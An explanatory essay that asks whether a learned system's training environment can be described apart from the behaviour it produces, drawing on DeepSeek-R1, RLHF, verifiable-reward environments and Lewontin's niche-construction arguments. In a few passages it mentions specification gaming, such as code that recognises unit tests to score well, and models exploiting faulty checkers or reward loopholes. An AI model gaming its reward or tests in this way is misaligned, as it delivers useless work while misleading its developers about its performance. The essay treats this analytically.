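# Can a learned system's training environment be specified without reference to the behaviour it produces?

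## What the question asks

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training instead of from rules written by a programmer. The best-known examples are large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and run it on data or tasks while an algorithm changes the weights to improve the network's performance by some measure. The training environment is, loosely, whatever the system is given during training: text, tasks, and scores for its attempts at them.

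When a learned system does something odd, people tend to explain it by the training, saying that the model does X because training rewarded X. This explanation is informative only if we can specify what training rewarded without referring to the model's behaviour. Otherwise, "training rewarded X" only restates that the model does X, and the same explanation could be given for any behaviour.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows the difference on a small scale. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. At that stage, "It says goblin because training rewarded goblins" would only have redescribed the habit. The company then compared outputs to the same problem with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and looked at how a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had scored them. The outputs with those words scored higher in 76.2%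 of the data sets in the audit. The comparison could have gone the other way, so it is evidence about the reward and gives the explanation some content. However, this is the company's account of its own model, and the percentage doesn't show how large the advantage was.

Psychologists had this argument much earlier about the law of effect, Edward Thorndike's proposal that animals repeat responses that lead to satisfying results. Critics complained that it amounted to "he learns because he learns". Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, replied that the law, properly spelled out, makes two claims, either of which could be false: that a certain stimulus strengthens responses in that species, and that without it the animal would not have learned in that setting. Explaining a system's behaviour by its training must also involve claims that could be false, and this requires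 a description of the training environment that does not depend on the behaviour.

### Three training runs

"Training environment" can mean two things that are easily confused. The *training specification* is everything the developers fix before a run: the data sources or task generator, the reward function if there is one, the update rule that changes the weights, the initial weights and the stopping rule. The *realised training distribution* is the inputs, situations and outcomes the model encountered during the run. How much the two differ depends on the kind of training.

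The simplest kind is next-token prediction on a fixed corpus. A token is a word or a piece of one. The network reads the start of a document and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that does come next more probable. The usual measure of error is the sum of −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the error, and a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Developers do not ultimately want a predictor of documents, but they train one because, as Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog explains, accurate prediction requires rich internal patterns. The blog gives the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution.

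In a run like this, the developers settle nearly everything except the model's behaviour in advance. They can fix the order of the documents beforehand, and nothing the model outputs enters the data, so the realised distribution is the corpus in that order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes networks of three designs trained on one body of web text, with six runs of each design from different random starting points and every run saved at 73 moments. The researchers wanted to know how the models' behaviour changes during training while the text stays the same. Earlier work had suggested that models fit themselves to longer and longer sequences of tokens as training goes on.

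Some stopping rules are hard to classify as independent of the model's behaviour. A developer may decide to stop training when the model's error on unseen text no longer falls. The developer sets this rule before the run, but when training stops depends on how the model performs.

Reinforcement learning is different because the model produces much of the material it learns from. A *policy* is the rule, here a trained network, that gives the probability of each action or output in each situation. A *reward* is a number that scores an outcome, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. In some training runs, an ordinary program computes the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such run in enough detail to follow step by step.

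The Chinese laboratory began with a model that had already learned from text, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It wrote a template that asked for reasoning first and an answer second, and collected questions in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The reward had two parts of equal weight, one for a correct result and one for keeping to the format. At each training step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 outputs to each. The update rule then scored every output against the others in its group:

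advantage = (reward of this output − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and all sixteen outputs keep the format. If four are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7. If fifteen are right, the same answer to the same question has an advantage of roughly 0.25. If none or all are right, every output earns the same reward, so the reward gives no push in any direction.

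Below, *selection pressure* refers to that push, meaning the direction and strength with which training changes the probability of a behaviour, given the current policy. The reward rule was identical in all of those cases, but the pressure differed because it also depends on what else the model was producing at the time.

*Expected return*, written J(π), is another quantity again. It is the average total reward that a policy π would earn under a given specification, whether or not anybody ever trains π. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, supply a convenient notation. They define an environment as a function ρ that gives, for every possible policy, the probability of each outcome o. If r(o) is the reward for that outcome, then

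J(π) = Σ ρ(o | π) r(o), summed over all outcomes.

If the example above also gave a point for correct format, a policy that always kept the format and got a quarter of the answers right would have an expected return of 1.25, even if no training run ever reached that policy. Reinforcement learning cannot directly reinforce an output that the model never produces, so a policy can have a high return without training exerting pressure towards it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, suggests that many current models finish reinforcement learning without trying certain high-scoring tricks.

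Everything the model wrote appeared only during DeepSeek's run, because the training was *on-policy*, meaning that it used data generated by the current policy itself (here, sometimes a version a few updates old). During the run, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew much longer, and at one point the model abruptly began to use the word "wait" more often while going back over its reasoning. The reward contained no term for length or for rechecking. DeepSeek-AI attributes the longer answers "solely" to the model's own adaptation. That is a little too strong, because it also reports that length and accuracy both jumped around step 8,200 of 10,400, when the developers doubled the maximum output length, so some of what looks like pure behaviour was a response to a change in the settings.

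Another detail of the update rule makes it harder to separate what comes before a run from what comes out of it. The rule also penalised drift from a reference model, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model in training. This schedule was part of the rule, but the replacement models did not exist when the run began.

No program can check an answer for tact, or for many other things that people want from a model. Reinforcement learning from human preferences, which Marklund and colleagues summarise, instead derives its reward from people's choices. A person looks at two records of what a system did and chooses one. After many such choices, the developers fit a neural network that predicts them, and derive a reward from it. In the common version, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is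 the reward, so a record whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance of being chosen. The developers then run reinforcement learning using this learned reward, much as DeepSeek did using its answer checker.

Before the judges compare any answers, the developers can fix the prompts, the judges' instructions, the model that writes the candidate answers and the method of fitting a reward function to the judges' choices. The reward function itself does not exist until the judges have made those choices, but it is fixed by the time reinforcement learning starts. Whether it belongs to the specification or to the results therefore depends on where one says the run starts. If the developers collect new comparisons partway through, using answers from the partly trained model, the reward function also changes during the run.

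Real projects mix these methods. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that DeepSeek used only programmed rewards in the first reinforcement stage of its finished R1 model and added learned preference rewards in a later one. DeepSeek built the helpfulness reward from 66,000 pairs of answers, each compared four times by another of its models rather than by people.

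### The behaviour designers want and the behaviour training yields

The question is whether one can describe a training environment without describing what the model came to do in it. Such a description may still mention behaviour, because a reward can name the behaviour it scores. DeepSeek's format rule, for example, rewarded reasoning placed between certain markers. One can state that rule without knowing whether the model learned to follow it, just as one can read an exam rubric that gives a mark for showing one's working without knowing whether any candidate did so.

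The *intended objective* is what the designers wanted, and the *proxy reward* is the number that a computer calculates and training uses in its place. The two can easily differ. Marklund and colleagues mention counting passed unit tests (small automatic checks on a piece of code) as one possible reward for a coding system. Code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers would score very well but be useless to its owner. Scoring well on the proxy reward while failing the intended objective is *specification gaming*, which many writers call reward hacking.

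"The behaviour that training yields" also includes more than what the model did during training. A policy assigns probabilities in situations that no run included, so two policies can agree on everything in training and differ afterwards. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the Alignment Forum essay, warns that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in use, depending on what motivated it. A full description of the environment may therefore leave much about the policy undetermined.

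### Four kinds of dependence

"The environment depends on the behaviour" is an ambiguous sentence. It has at least four readings, and road traffic offers an example of each.

Under *definitional dependence*, one cannot describe the environment without mentioning the behaviour. For example, a "rat run", in British usage, is a residential street that drivers use to avoid the main road. One can give the street's width and length without mentioning drivers, but explaining what makes it a rat run requires mentioning them.

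*Causal dependence* means that the behaviour changes the environment during training. For example, drivers who divert to a quiet street fill it up and soon make it slow too.

A specification has *design dependence* when its designers chose or revised it after seeing behaviour, as when a council watches traffic for a month and then puts in speed humps.

*Evidential dependence* means that people can know what the environment was only from the behaviour. For example, a pedestrian too far away to see the road surface notices that every car brakes at the same spot and concludes that there must be a hump.

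The answer to one of these can be yes while the answer to another is no. The hump was built because of how people drove, and the distant pedestrian knows of it only from how they drive now, but its height in centimetres can be stated without mentioning drivers. DeepSeek's language reward has the same structure. An early version of the model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This is a clear case of design dependence, but the reward is just one word count divided by another, and a person who had never heard of the mixing could write it down.

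In the goblin case, OpenAI reports that outputs with creature words went back into the data for further training, which is causal dependence, and that it later removed the reward responsible and filtered the data, which is design dependence. One could still describe that data text by text without mentioning how the next model would behave after training on it. Conversely, describing a set of questions as "the ones this model gets wrong" mentions behaviour, even though the model has not altered any of the questions.

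The answer may also differ between the specification and the realised distribution. The specification contains only the rules for producing and scoring outputs. In on-policy training, the realised distribution contains the model's own outputs, so a complete description of it must include the model's behaviour. Much of the dispute is about which of the two should be called the environment.

### Three positions

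The first position is that developers can fully describe the environment before training, in terms that hold for any policy, and that what the model then learns to do is a separate fact. The opposing position is that nobody can describe a learner's environment without referring to what the learner does. It draws on the biologist Richard Lewontin's objection that organisms partly determine their own environments. An intermediate position is that the description must refer to the behaviours open to the learner, but not to the behaviour that training produces.

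## The case that the environment can be specified independently

Reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical description of an environment, and it makes no reference to what any learner ends up doing. A *Markov decision process*, named after the mathematician Andrei Markov, consists of five things:

M = (S, A, P, R, γ)

S is the set of possible states, or situations, and A is the set of actions open to the learner. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking it. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy, written π in Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and most other textbooks, is not one of these five.

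Expected return follows from this list as soon as someone supplies a policy. Let μ(s₀) be the probability of starting in state s₀. The probability of a particular sequence τ of states and actions is then

ρ(τ | π) = μ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The total reward for that sequence is

G(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

and the expected return is the average over all sequences:

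J(π) = Σ ρ(τ | π) G(τ)

This is the sum from the previous section, with a whole sequence as the outcome. The policy enters only through the factors marked π, and everything else is fixed before anyone chooses a policy. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the agent does not know at first which environment it is in, so it learns about the environment and then chooses a policy. That order makes sense only if the environment's properties do not depend on what the agent does later.

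AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, is a fairly clear real example of an environment that can be specified independently. It works in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs line by line. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) defines the state as what Lean currently shows as still unproved, and an action as a tactic, a command that carries out one step of a proof. Lean runs the tactic and either produces the next state or reports an error. The reward is a small penalty, such as −1, for each step short of a finished proof. With a penalty of −1 and no discounting, a policy that always incurs four penalties has an expected return of −4, and one that incurs two penalties half the time and ten the other half has an expected return of −6. One can calculate both returns without knowing which policy, if either, training would produce.

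The five-part list doesn't fit every system exactly. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) built a smaller prover in which a tactic can split one goal into several, to be proved separately. They note that this departs from a simple Markov decision process. Their reward is minus the depth of the finished proof, so an induction with one step to split the problem and three steps for each half earns −4, although it contains seven steps. This rule too applies to any proof, whichever prover finds it.

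### Frozen text and written rules

Developers can specify much of a real training environment precisely, which matters because a definition on paper would be of little use if real environments were too vague or changeable to fit it. For a body of text, they can compute a hash of each file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of Polish writing from before 1918, whose makers recorded a hash of each of the 298,102 documents they had collected and checked the copy used in every later step against that list. The writing predates language models, so its authors were not responding to one.

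A training run depends on the order of the documents and the way computers do arithmetic, as well as on the text. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. Two people who follow the same recipe therefore end up with slightly different weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that their company, Gensyn, trained a model on 400 billion tokens in a way that removes this problem. A single starting number, or seed, and the lists of source files determine the order of the documents, however many machines take part. The software also forces every chip to add in the same order. Anyone with the released files can repeat any single step of the training on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. This method made the run about five times slower than an optimised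 one.

Even for this run, an advance description could not have included one item, the list of skipped updates. The developers had set a rule that skips five updates whenever the gradient, the calculated change to the weights, is larger than a fixed limit. The gradient depends on the current weights as well as on the text, so nobody could have known beforehand when the rule would apply. It applied twice, skipping ten of the 80,957 steps. Donaghy and colleagues had also changed the model's design after seeing earlier attempts become unstable. This is design dependence, as with DeepSeek's language reward, and it does not make the final recipe harder to state.

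Rewards can be equally explicit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, calls rewards that a program computes, like those in DeepSeek's run, verifiable, and notes that the same answer always earns the same score. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, go further and define a whole environment this way. Theirs has three parts:

E = (I, P, R)

I is a template for the question, P is a program that generates problems to fill it (here P does not stand for transition probabilities), and R is a program that scores the answer. In the sorting environment, P generates an array of numbers, I is the instruction to put them in ascending order, and R compares the model's answer with the output of a sorting program. The researchers wrote 400 such environments by hand. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) had already released *REASONING GYM*, a library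 of more than 100 similar generators and checkers.

The Sudoku environment is stronger evidence than the sorting one. Several grids may solve the same puzzle, so the checker tests whether the grid obeys the rules of Sudoku instead of comparing it with a stored solution. In another environment, the program selects a function, differentiates it, and gives the model the result to integrate, so the checker only has to compare the answer with the original function. The people who write these programs don't need to know how a model will attempt the task or whether it will succeed. R is defined for every answer that could be submitted, most of which no model will ever write.

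Checkers do contain mistakes. Kripner and Straka found that the Lean interface they used had accepted some invalid proofs. But a faulty checker's code still determines what it accepts, so one can describe this without watching a model exploit the fault. Lean has little code to inspect, because a small core program, the kernel, makes the final check. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) calls this code base "small" and "auditable".

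The approach is more seriously limited by what programs can check. *What Broke & Why* concedes that they mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness. A defender of independent specification can reply that a fitted reward model is also a file that someone can freeze and hash. That is true, but a person learns far less from reading that file than from reading the rules of Sudoku.

The initial weights must also be specified, and in reinforcement learning these usually come from an earlier training run. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the leading open experiments with verifiable rewards began from models whose developers had not disclosed the earlier training data. The Olmo team ran its own experiments from a model with public data and removed overlaps between the data for the two stages, so an outsider can describe the model's whole training history.

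### Running it again with another learner

Researchers routinely put different models in the same environment by replacing the initial weights and keeping the rest of the specification. This would be hard to explain if the environment were defined by what one model did in it.

Zeng and colleagues trained four models with quite different histories on the same nested sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments. All four models did better on 50 unfamiliar environments when they had trained on a larger set. The claim that training on more kinds of problem improves results on new kinds is about the environments, and results from any of the four models could have contradicted it. Nobody could have tested this claim if each model had, by definition, an environment that no other model could share.

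Researchers can also vary finer details of the learner and its data separately. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty training runs of small language models, some of which changed only the order of the data and some only the initial weights. The researchers released the data orders so others can reuse them.

The tightest control comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which used two saved versions of one model, the second trained on 5 billion more tokens. Both learned off-policy from the same stored answers, with the same randomly assigned rewards. Over 16 runs, the later version gained more on average, and its results varied more.

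In this experiment, even the realised training distribution was the same, yet the learners' behaviour differed, so a complete description of what they met cannot have contained what they learned. The experiment also rules out the stronger claim that the environment alone explains the result. The rewards favoured nothing in particular, so reward cannot explain the gain. The difference between the two outcomes must come from the learners or from chance, which 16 runs make less likely but do not rule out.

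Biologists can repeat evolution in flasks of bacteria, but they can't put a different ancestor on the savannah ten million years ago and see how it evolves. The argument that organism and environment are inseparable may be persuasive partly because nobody can separate them in the wild.

### When someone sets the criterion

Lewontin himself gives this view some support. In *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (1983), he argues that selection does not work on a ready-made list of traits. He imagines a lizard whose size and choice of hunting ground together decide how well it catches insects. If the climate warms, the lizard risks overheating. Its size then matters jointly with its colour, because both affect how fast it heats up, and its hunting ground matters for avoiding heat as well as for catching insects. Which features belong together as a trait depends on the animal's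 circumstances, including where it chooses to spend its time.

He then makes an exception for artificial selection, where, he writes, "the selectors define the traits". A soybean breeder may define yield as the dry weight of the beans while soybean cake fetches a good price, and as oil per hectare when the market changes. In both cases, anyone can read the definition before the seeds are planted.

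A developer who writes a reward function is in much the same position as the breeder, and a program applies the definition more consistently than a person using scales. Lewontin's objection should therefore have less force against Zeng and colleagues' Sudoku checker than against a biologist's account of a niche. It is unclear how much less, because his concession concerns traits, not environments, and he immediately adds that neither exists independently. Choosing what to measure also doesn't determine what produces the measurement. Lewontin notes that a breeder who counts how often rats bite may be selecting for sensitive tails.

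### Environment or raw material

The case so far establishes that developers can state, copy and reuse the files and the code, but not that the files and the code do the selecting. Zeng and colleagues' own results give a reason to doubt that they do. Their update rule discards any problem for which all of the model's sampled answers earn the same reward. In one comparison, they trained a model on sorting and multiplication with the difficulty fixed at the lowest levels, and the share of usable problems eventually fell to zero. The generator and the checker had not changed, but they no longer exerted any selection pressure because the model had mastered every problem the generator could produce.

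A small calculation separates the policy's share in the pressure from the specification's. Suppose a model chooses option A with probability p and option B otherwise, and the options earn r_A and r_B. Then J = p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B. If a single weight θ sets the probability through p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−θ), the slope of J with respect to θ is

p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

The slope depends on the difference in reward between the two options, which the specification sets, and on how often the policy chooses A. With rewards of 1 and 0, the slope is 0.25 when the model chooses A half the time, and about 0.01 when it chooses A once in a hundred tries.

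In this example the policy affects only the strength of the pressure. When a task takes several steps, the policy can also affect the direction. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves this for a simple setting in which consistently choosing the correct sub-task guarantees the reward, while consistently choosing the wrong one earns it half the time. If the starting model picks the correct sub-task often enough, training favours that choice throughout; otherwise, the same reward favours the wrong one throughout.

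A defender of independent specification can reasonably reply that the formula for the slope holds for every p, just as a tax table holds for every income. A tax table is not made circular by the fact that a person's bill depends on what they earn. On this account, the specification gives the pressure on any policy, so the description remains independent. But explaining why a particular model behaves as it does requires knowing the pressures that acted on that model, and finding those requires knowing which policies it passed through during training. If "the environment" means whatever was doing the selecting halfway through a run, it consists of both the files and the model's own policy at that moment.

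## The case that it cannot: Lewontin's objection from biology

Lewontin objected to what he called classical Darwinism. On that view, mutations arise regardless of what organisms need, and climate, terrain and other species change independently of the organisms that must live with them. Organisms that happen to suit their surroundings leave more descendants, so over time the species comes to fit a niche that existed before it adapted. A biologist can therefore describe the problem a species faced and then explain its features as the solution. A developer who describes a reward function and then uses it to explain a model's habits reasons the same way. *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* raises two difficulties for this kind of explanation, one conceptual and one factual.

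### The niche before the organism

A biologist who says that a species evolved to fit a niche needs some way to identify the niche as it was before the species existed. Lewontin doubted that there is one, because the same physical world contains endless possible niches. Countless combinations of plants, in exact proportions, would nourish an insect, but no insect eats them. Snakes live in the grass, but no animal crawls on its stomach, lays eggs and eats grass. Anyone who says that the snake's niche existed before snakes did must either say the same of the grass-eater's niche or give a physical rule that distinguishes the two.

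Ecologists don't use any such rule. Lewontin noted that they describe a bird's niche by listing things the bird does, such as what it eats, where it nests and with what materials, how long it forages in each part of the tree and how it courts. If that list is the niche, the niche can't have existed before the bird evolved to fit it. "The bird evolved these habits to fit its niche" then explains no more than "it says goblin because training rewarded goblins" did before anyone had examined the reward.

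The factual difficulty is that organisms help determine their surroundings. Thrushes break snail shells on stones, so the stones at the foot of a tree are part of a thrush's environment and the bark is not, while the reverse is true for a woodpecker. Breaking shells became a problem for thrushes only when they evolved to eat snails. Organisms also change their surroundings physically. White pines in New England cast such dense shade that their own seedlings can't grow beneath them, so hardwoods replace them. Bodies even change the form in which outside events reach them. Ants that forage only in the shade experience sunshine briefly as heat, but over a longer period as hunger.

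Lewontin concluded that organisms "construct every aspect of their environment themselves". His examples don't support a claim that strong. He deals with gravity, the obvious exception, by pointing out that bacteria suspended in liquid largely escape it because they are small, and that their genes make them small. But a bacterium's size only changes how much gravity affects it, not how strong gravity is.

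### Two pairs of equations

Lewontin put the factual difficulty into symbols. Let O stand for the organism, meaning the current state of an evolving species, and E for its environment. The classical view then consists of two equations:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

The left-hand sides are rates of change over time. The function f is the rule by which the species evolves. It contains E because the environment does the selecting, and O because different species respond differently to the same conditions. The function g is the rule by which the environment changes, and it contains only E, so the environment follows its own course whatever the species does. Call these the one-way equations. Lewontin proposed to replace them with coupled ones:

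dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

The only difference is the O in the last line, but it means that cause and effect are no longer neatly separate. Lewontin's example is the sea lion, whose ancestor was a land carnivore for which water was at first only a marginal habitat. A slight change in the animal's body led it to spend more of its energy in the water. This changed which limbs worked best, and limbs better suited to swimming made the water more important still, so the ancestor never faced the complete problem of living as a sea lion.

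He left f and g unspecified. *Diversity and its causes*, an article on Lewontin's work, credits the biologist John Odling-Smee with developing the equations into a formal theory of niche construction, the process by which organisms alter the selection pressures on themselves and others.

### Defining the environment and changing it

The equations express the factual difficulty but not the conceptual one. To write g(O, E), one must already be able to say what E is apart from O. If the environment were by definition whatever the organism does, there would be only one changing quantity, and the second equation would describe nothing separate from the first. The conceptual difficulty is a claim that the environment can't be defined without the organism, while the factual one is mostly a claim that the organism causes changes in the environment, and either can be true without the other.

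In the pine example, the environment depends on the organism only causally. The pines darken the forest floor, but a person with a light meter can record how dark it is without mentioning pines. Whether a stone belongs to the thrush's environment depends on what the bird does with stones, but this dependence is not causal, because a thrush that starts eating snails does not change the weight or hardness of any stone.

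The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith uses "construct" more narrowly than Lewontin. Bedau (1996) explains in *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments* that, in this narrower sense, an organism constructs its environment only if it changes the intrinsic properties of things outside it. A beaver therefore constructs its environment when it dams a stream, but a thrush doesn't do so merely by making stones relevant to its life.

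Aaby and Ramsey do not accept this restriction. In *Three Kinds of Niche Construction*, they also count changes to the organism itself. When a growing lion becomes able to kill healthy adult wildebeest, they regard this as construction because the lion has changed its causal relations with its prey, even though the prey are the same as before. The disagreement is partly about the word "niche". Odling-Smee and his colleagues define a niche as the sum of the selection pressures on a population, which is close to what the philosopher Robert Brandon calls the selective environment. A niche in this sense is a relation between an animal and its surroundings, so a change in either alters it. If "niche" instead means the savannah and its wildebeest, then only the lion has changed.

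Even when causal dependence is complete, one can define everything in advance. Tanaka, Godfrey-Smith and Kerr, in *The dual landscape model of adaptation and niche construction*, replace Lewontin's unspecified functions with slopes:

dP/dt = μ ∂φ_P/∂P

dE/dt = λ ∂φ_E/∂E

P is a measurable trait, such as the surface chemistry of a virus. The function φ_P(P, E) gives the fitness of each trait value P in each environment E, and μ sets how fast the trait evolves. The function φ_E(P, E) is the counterpart for the environment, and its peaks are the environmental states that the organisms' activity tends to bring about. P and E change at the same time, P in the direction that increases φ_P and E in the direction that increases φ_E.

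In one of their examples, P is the type of a pathogen and E is the type that its hosts' immune systems remember. The pathogen's fitness is

φ_P = w(1 − e^(−(P − E)²/σ²))

where w is the fitness of a strain that the hosts have never met and σ measures how widely immunity to one strain covers similar ones. A strain that exactly matches the hosts' memory has a fitness of zero, and one that differs from it by σ has about 63% of w. The pathogen therefore evolves away from what the hosts remember, their immunity catches up, and the chase never ends. The pathogen continually changes its own environment, but the formula covers every combination of strain and memory, including those that never occur. Anyone can write it down before the chase begins.

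Biologists have often compared evolving on a landscape to walking on a trampoline, because the surface moves with every step. Tanaka and colleagues keep the surfaces fixed by treating the environment as another direction in which the system can move. This requires them to specify φ_P for all environments and φ_E for all traits, which is possible in a model with two variables but much harder for a forest ecosystem.

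### Convergent evolution

Unrelated lineages often evolve similar forms. Insects, birds and bats all evolved wings, from different body parts, and Australia's marsupial "wolves" and "moles" resemble the placental kinds although they evolved separately. If niches exist only through their occupants, it is hard to see why such different occupants would keep producing the same niches. The problems of flight and burrowing seem to have existed before any animal solved them.

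Lewontin answered that evolution does not inevitably fill niches, since there are no marsupial whales, bats or hoofed animals. That is true, but a niche can exist while empty. To say that no marsupial fills the bat's niche, one must also describe that niche without reference to a marsupial in it. Lewontin could object that the description still depends on an actual organism, the placental bat. But it would not depend on the organism whose evolution it was supposed to explain, which is the independence a non-circular explanation needs.

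He also conceded that if niches don't exist independently, "some other explanation of convergence must be found". Shared ancestry might explain part of the convergence between marsupial and placental wolves, since both began as small mammals with similar skeletons and teeth. It would explain less about the wings of bats and insects, which have little anatomy in common. But both fly in the same air, and its density does not depend on either of them.

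Convergence therefore counts against the claim that organisms construct everything about their environments. It is much weaker evidence that the list of niches was complete in advance. Lewontin pointed out that horses, rabbits, kangaroos, snakes and grasshoppers all cross the same ground, but only the horse has hooves. The ground makes hooves useful to a large four-legged animal that runs at a certain speed, so a biologist has to mention that kind of animal to state the problem that hooves solve.

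### Whether adaptation runs one way

Even if Lewontin's coupled equations are right, biologists can still explain organisms by their environments, because E remains in the equation for O. Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *On construction*, calls these explanations externalist, and calls explanations of environmental features by organisms constructive. The two kinds are compatible. For example, a biologist can explain a beaver's webbed feet by the pond and the pond by the beaver's ancestors. The coupled equations contradict only what Godfrey-Smith calls asymmetric externalism, which adds that organisms do not explain their environments.

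Biologists dispute whether anyone believed that. Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, consider the one-way equations a misleading account of standard theory. They point out that Darwin wrote a book in 1881 about earthworms living in soil that earthworms had altered. Svensson (2017), in *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process*, likewise cites long-established work on frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. In the classic model of sex ratios, for example, parents who produce sons have an advantage when males are scarce, and the advantage shrinks as sons become common. This is a fair correction to Lewontin's history, but it supports the coupled equations.

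Fromhage and Houston defend a different asymmetry, which they take from the biologist George Williams: organisms adapt to their environments, but environments never adapt to organisms. They grant that beavers change streams. But they argue that natural selection moves organisms towards traits that raise the fitness of the individuals that have them, and that no comparable process moves environments towards suiting beavers.

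Fromhage and Houston argue that the beaver's ability to build dams is an ordinary adaptation to a landscape of undammed creeks, so the dam is not a counterexample, even though beavers both build it and benefit from it. If people filled the landscape with ready-made dams and lakes, the ability would be useless, and selection would probably act against it, at least if it had drawbacks. Similarly, regular deliveries of dead prey would make a cheetah's build less suited to its surroundings, even if the cheetah ate well.

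Supporters of niche construction think this account should begin earlier. According to *Multiple routes to adaptation*, they hold that earlier earthworms changed the soil and so created the conditions that now select among earthworms, which means natural selection alone does not explain the fit between worm and soil. But this doesn't refute Williams's asymmetry, because earlier worms can have created the present conditions even if selection is the only process that systematically improves the worms.

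Lewontin thought that biologists had no workable standard for judging improvement. Counting offspring can mislead, because in a growing population early offspring contribute more than late ones. Calling whatever spreads "fitter" is circular, because "it spread because it was fitter" would then mean only that it spread. Fromhage and Houston agree with both criticisms and propose weighting each offspring by its reproductive value, which is its expected contribution to the future gene pool. For a trained model, expected return is a standard of this kind, and the developers have written down the reward it averages.

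Fromhage and Houston's definition of "environment" is closer to Lewontin's view than their conclusion is. They use the word for all the conditions that determine how much fitness each possible trait would bring, including the species' own current traits, and not for the physical habitat alone. Beavers' webbed feet make dam-building more worthwhile, so they are part of the environment in which dam-building evolves. Biologists who use the word this way have to describe beavers to describe the environment, but only beavers as they are now, not the habits that selection will later produce.

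### Weights and data in place of organism and environment

To apply the equations to a learned system, replace O with the model's weights, θ, and E with the data it is training on, D. Training moves in steps, so a rate of change becomes a change per step. For next-token prediction on a fixed corpus, the one-way equations hold almost exactly:

dθ/dt = f(θ, D)

dD/dt = g(D)

Here f is the update rule, which uses the current weights and the text, and g is the schedule that brings in the next batch of documents. The weights do not appear in g. The description that Fromhage and Houston reject as a caricature of biology is therefore accurate for a common way of training language models.

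On-policy reinforcement learning is different, but it doesn't quite match the coupled equations either. In the simplest case, the model writes new data at every step and the developers discard the old, so the data have no history of their own. They depend only on the current weights and on the task generator and reward function, which can share the letter S:

D = h(θ, S)

Putting this into the update rule gives, on average over the randomness of the model's outputs,

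dθ/dt = f(θ, h(θ, S))

D no longer appears. A follower of Lewontin can say that no separate environment remains, because the model is learning from its own behaviour, while a defender of independent specification can say that everything on the right except θ existed before the run. Both are correct, and they draw the boundary of the system in different places. Bedau makes a similar observation about cellular automata, grids of simple cells that each change state according to their neighbours. A single cell's environment is its neighbours, but if the system is the whole grid, nothing outside it explains what it does.

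The coupled equations fit best when old data persist and the model adds to them. Suppose that a phrase occurs in a share d of the training texts and that the model uses it with probability p. Training moves p towards d, while new texts written by the model move d towards p at the same speed. If d starts at 60% and p at 20%, they meet at 40%. If p starts at 50% instead, they meet at 55%. With a fixed corpus, p would rise to 60% in both cases. In the first case, someone who saw only the final data would find the phrase in 40% of the texts and might use that figure to explain the model's habit, although the model's own texts had helped to produce it. The result is still determined by the two rules and the two starting values, which were all available at the outset.

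Lewontin's point about relevance applies even to fixed text. Training usually measures error as −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, and the push towards that token is proportional to 1 − p. A token that the model rates at 1% therefore produces 99 times the push of one that it rates at 99%. The same sentence can exert strong pressure early in training and almost none later, just as the same stone matters to a thrush but not to a woodpecker. This isn't construction in Godfrey-Smith's narrow sense, because the text itself hasn't changed.

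The conceptual difficulty applies least well to training. Lewontin asked what distinguishes one niche from endless other possible ones before anything occupies it. In training, a developer makes that distinction by choosing a task and writing it down. A program that checks Sudoku grids defines a problem even if no model ever solves it. The difficulty returns only if "environment" means the selection pressures on a particular model, since these depend on what that model already does.

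### A designer, a log and a single network

Developers also revise the specification after seeing behaviour. An equation for this would make the change in S depend on both S and what the developers have observed, and Lewontin's equations include no counterpart to it. These revisions also complicate the asymmetry that Fromhage and Houston defend, because here a directed process does change the environment, as with DeepSeek's language reward. Developers direct these changes towards what they want, which need not suit the model's existing behaviour. For example, when they close a loophole in a reward function, the policy that had exploited it loses reward.

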